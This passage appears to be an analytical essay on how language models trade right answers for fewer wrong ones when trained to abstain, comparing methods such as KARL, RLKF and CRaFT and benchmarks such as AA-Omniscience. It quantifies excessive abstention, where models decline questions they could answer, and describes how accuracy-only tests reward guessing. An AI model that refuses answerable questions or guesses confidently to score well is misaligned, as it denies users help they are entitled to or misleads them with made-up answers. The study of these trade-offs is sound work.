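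In reinforcement learning, the rest of the training can raise accuracy, which hides some of the right answers lost to abstention. On TriviaQA, KARL took Llama 3.1 8B from 71.6% right and 27.1% wrong to 67.9% and 8.6%, a loss of 0.20 right answers for each wrong answer avoided. But rewarding right answers alone had raised the same model to 76.8% right and 23.2% wrong. Compared with that version, KARL lost 8.9 points of right answers to avoid 14.6 points of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.61. The 0.20 ratio is the relevant one for a developer choosing between KARL and the original model, and 0.61 for one who would otherwise train the model for accuracy.

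### A starting point that was never the model's accuracy

Zhu and colleagues introduce the problem of excessive abstention with figures from the Idk study. They write that training lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. In each pair, the lower figure is the share of test questions the trained model answered correctly, but the higher figure is the share labelled known.

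The mistake is easy to make because Cheng and colleagues print 45.05% in the top row of their results table, in the column for right answers, and call it an upper bound. Scores can exceed it because their scoring credits any right answer, including one to a question labelled unknown. The untrained Llama-2-Chat 7B had already done so, with 58.9% on these questions in experiments by Xu and colleagues and 54.0% in Zhu and colleagues' own experiments.

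The fall on TriviaQA was therefore about 25 to 30 points, rather than the 16.5 implied by the quoted figures. On Natural Questions, Zhu and colleagues measured 29.3% for the untrained model, so the fall was about 13 points instead of 9. Differences in prompts and marking make these estimates rough, but the correction changes how supervised tuning compares with other methods. The Idk model gave 6 wrong answers per 100 questions. If the untrained model had got 45.05% right and the rest wrong, the loss ratio would be 16.5/48.95, or 0.34, which is better than RLKF's. With the measured baselines, the ratio is 0.64 or 0.92, which is clearly worse than RLKF's.

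### A training fault or a choice of cut-off

Zhu and colleagues treat excessive abstention, where a model declines questions it could have answered correctly, as a training fault that cleaner labels should fix. Cheng and colleagues lean toward the same view, calling the lost answers an "alignment tax" that preference learning can reduce.

The other explanation is that the developer has chosen a cut-off, which should depend on how much errors harm the user. This view also appears in the Idk paper, which describes a high known threshold as a conservative strategy and a low one as aggressive. Xu and colleagues reflect it too, in the adjustable weight α in the simpler version of their reliability score.

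A made-up example shows why some loss of right answers is unavoidable. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in five groups of 20, and has an exact estimate of its chance of being right in each group. It declines to answer one group at a time, starting with the group it is least likely to get right.

| Chance of being right | Right lost / wrong avoided in this group | Ratio for this group | Ratio for all groups declined so far |
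|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 / 18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 6 / 14 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 14 / 6 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 18 / 2 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Even though this model makes no mistakes about what it knows, it loses some right answers with every group of questions it declines. The number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided also rises as it declines more groups. By the time the overall ratio reaches 0.43, the latest refusals lose one right answer for each wrong answer avoided. A low overall ratio can therefore hide a final group of refusals that few users would want.

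If training were at fault, the model might decline questions from the 0.7 group while still answering those from the 0.3 group. Better training could then replace answers to the second group with answers to the first, giving more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If developers are only moving a cut-off, right and wrong answers should rise or fall together, and each further refusal should be more likely than the last to lose a right answer.

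Some results fit the idea of a fault. On TriviaQA, RLKF gave about 8 more right answers per 100 than Meta's cautious system prompt did, and half as many wrong ones. On Llama 2, plain labels gave 4.3 more right answers and 3.4 fewer wrong ones than the prompt that allowed the model to decline. One trained model sometimes beats another on both counts, too. REIN beat the three-valued reward on average across its four test sets, and GRAIT beat CRaFT for Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge.

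Many of the reported improvements, however, look like a change of cut-off:

- The certainty filter from CRaFT, used alone on TriviaQA, gave Llama 2 3.9 more right answers per 100 than plain labels and 2.2 more wrong ones. For Llama 3, the increases were 3.7 and 4.8.
- On MMLU, plain labels cost Llama 3 only 2.9 right answers and avoided 11.5 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.25. Going on from plain labels to the full CRaFT method cost another 10.6 right answers and avoided 12.0 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.88.
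- On TriviaQA, the three-valued reward gave Llama 3.1 6.5 fewer right answers than KARL and 2.3 fewer wrong ones, so each extra wrong answer avoided cost 2.8 right ones.
- In the Idk study, going by the figures in the team's code repository, choosing supervised tuning over best-of-10 also cost 2.8 right answers for each extra wrong one avoided.

Losing 2.8 right answers for each wrong answer avoided suits a user who wants an answer only when it has more than about a 74% chance of being right. So whether supervised tuning made the Idk model too cautious, as Cheng and colleagues concluded, depends partly on the user.

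Better training can clearly save some right answers, most obviously when compared with prompting alone. But an increase in right answers shows that the model's judgement has improved only if wrong answers did not rise too. If both numbers changed, a fair test would first adjust one model until the two gave the same number of wrong answers, or answered the same share of questions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did for selective answering.

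### Why one cut-off cannot serve two users

Suppose two people question the model in the five-group example. One is settling a friendly argument about when a film came out, and a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The other is a parent asking how much of a medicine a child can safely take. For the parent, a wrong answer might do four times as much harm as a right one does good, though the figure could be far higher for a dangerous drug. With these ratios, the break-even rule puts the cut-off for answering at 0.2 for the film question and 0.8 for the medicine question.

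The table shows how each would fare with 100 questions at three different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Right / wrong / declined | Score for the film fan (L = 0.25) | Score for the parent (L = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 / 32 / 20 | 40 | −80 |
| 0.4 | 42 / 18 / 40 | 37.5 | −30 |
| 0.8 | 18 / 2 / 80 | 17.5 | 10 |

No row is best for both the film fan and the parent, even though the model judges its own chances perfectly. With the compromise in the middle row, the film fan loses almost nothing, but the parent would be better off with a model that never answered. At 0.8, the parent gains, but the film fan loses more than half of the benefit.

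Sorting questions by subject would only partly help. A pharmacist and a parent might type the same question about a dose, but a wrong answer matters little to a pharmacist who checks every figure in a reference book, while the parent may act on it at once. Each question is labelled "answer" or "decline" regardless of who asks it, so training on these labels applies the same cut-off to both people.

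Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, and consider it impractical because those harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the cut-off in the instructions instead. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, which is the break-even rule solved for L. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

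A single model can be the best at every cut-off t if the instructions state t. Kalai and colleagues argue that without it, no model can be the best for everyone unless it is always correct. They call the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration" and suggest checking it by comparing right and wrong answers across several values of t. But in experiments by Terven and colleagues and by Moon, trained models responded only weakly or inconsistently to cut-offs in the prompt, so developers can't yet assume that stating the cut-off is enough.

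### How tests reward guessing

The stated penalty is part of Kalai and colleagues' wider argument about why models guess. They first derive a lower limit on errors after pretraining. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

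A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, but such a program would be nearly useless as a general assistant. Developers can always avoid errors by giving up some right answers, and the way tests are scored affects whether they have a reason to do so.

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so by the break-even rule a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines an abstention may still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts. The researchers doubt that new hallucination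 tests will help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses, so they want the main tests to include stated penalties for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has such penalties, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the claim about developers is less certain. Experiments by Wei et al. and Gao et al. partly support it, since models almost stopped abstaining when reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers. A public benchmark has a less direct effect, because it changes a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it. The paper argues that they do, but doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks influence them.

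### Wrong answers and abstentions in deployed models

The paper cites the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a separate heading for a newer test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software to 36 models. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

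The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it sets L at 1. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth out of 36. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A rate of 81% means the model gave a wrong answer to about four in five of the questions it did not get right.

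The table turns these scores into shares of all questions, rounded to whole numbers. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reported an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Both Claude models are from Anthropic.

| Model, November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
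|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | about −10 |

On accuracy alone, GPT-5 ties with Grok 4 and beats Claude 4.1 Opus, but the order reverses when errors are also counted. Claude gave about 3 fewer right answers per 100 than GPT-5 and 18 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, attributes Anthropic's position to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

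These differences also suggest that benchmarks alone don't explain why models guess. All these companies' models are ranked on the same accuracy tests, yet GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and Claude 4.1 Opus to about 49%. Evidently, developers have some choice in how often their models guess, or their training methods differ in ways that accuracy tests don't determine.

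The index suits only some users. Gemini 3 Pro leads at L = 1, but it gave about 9 more wrong answers per 100 than Claude 4.1 Opus, along with 17 more right ones, so Claude is the better choice above L = 1.9. At L = 4, the parent's figure, all five models score below a model that never answers. They were far from a cautious user's cut-off even when told to abstain if unsure. The questions were chosen to be hard for leading models, though, so this doesn't mean that parents should never use these models.

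Chinese models appear at both ends of the results. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 scored well on general ability but poorly on the index because of its high hallucination rate, and that Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Llama 3.1 405B, a much older Meta model. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro with the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 25%. Two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rates, at 17% and 22%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 a few months earlier. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, so MiMo must have failed to answer at least 43% of the questions fully correctly. It gave wrong answers to a quarter of those, or between 11% and 25% of all questions.

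A model can get a low hallucination rate by judging well when to abstain, by following the test's instruction closely, or by declining almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a Chinese model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list in June 2026, at 1%. A model that small can store relatively few of the facts tested, so it probably reached 1% by declining most of the questions. The rate alone doesn't show how many right answers it lost this way, so readers also need the share of questions it answered correctly.
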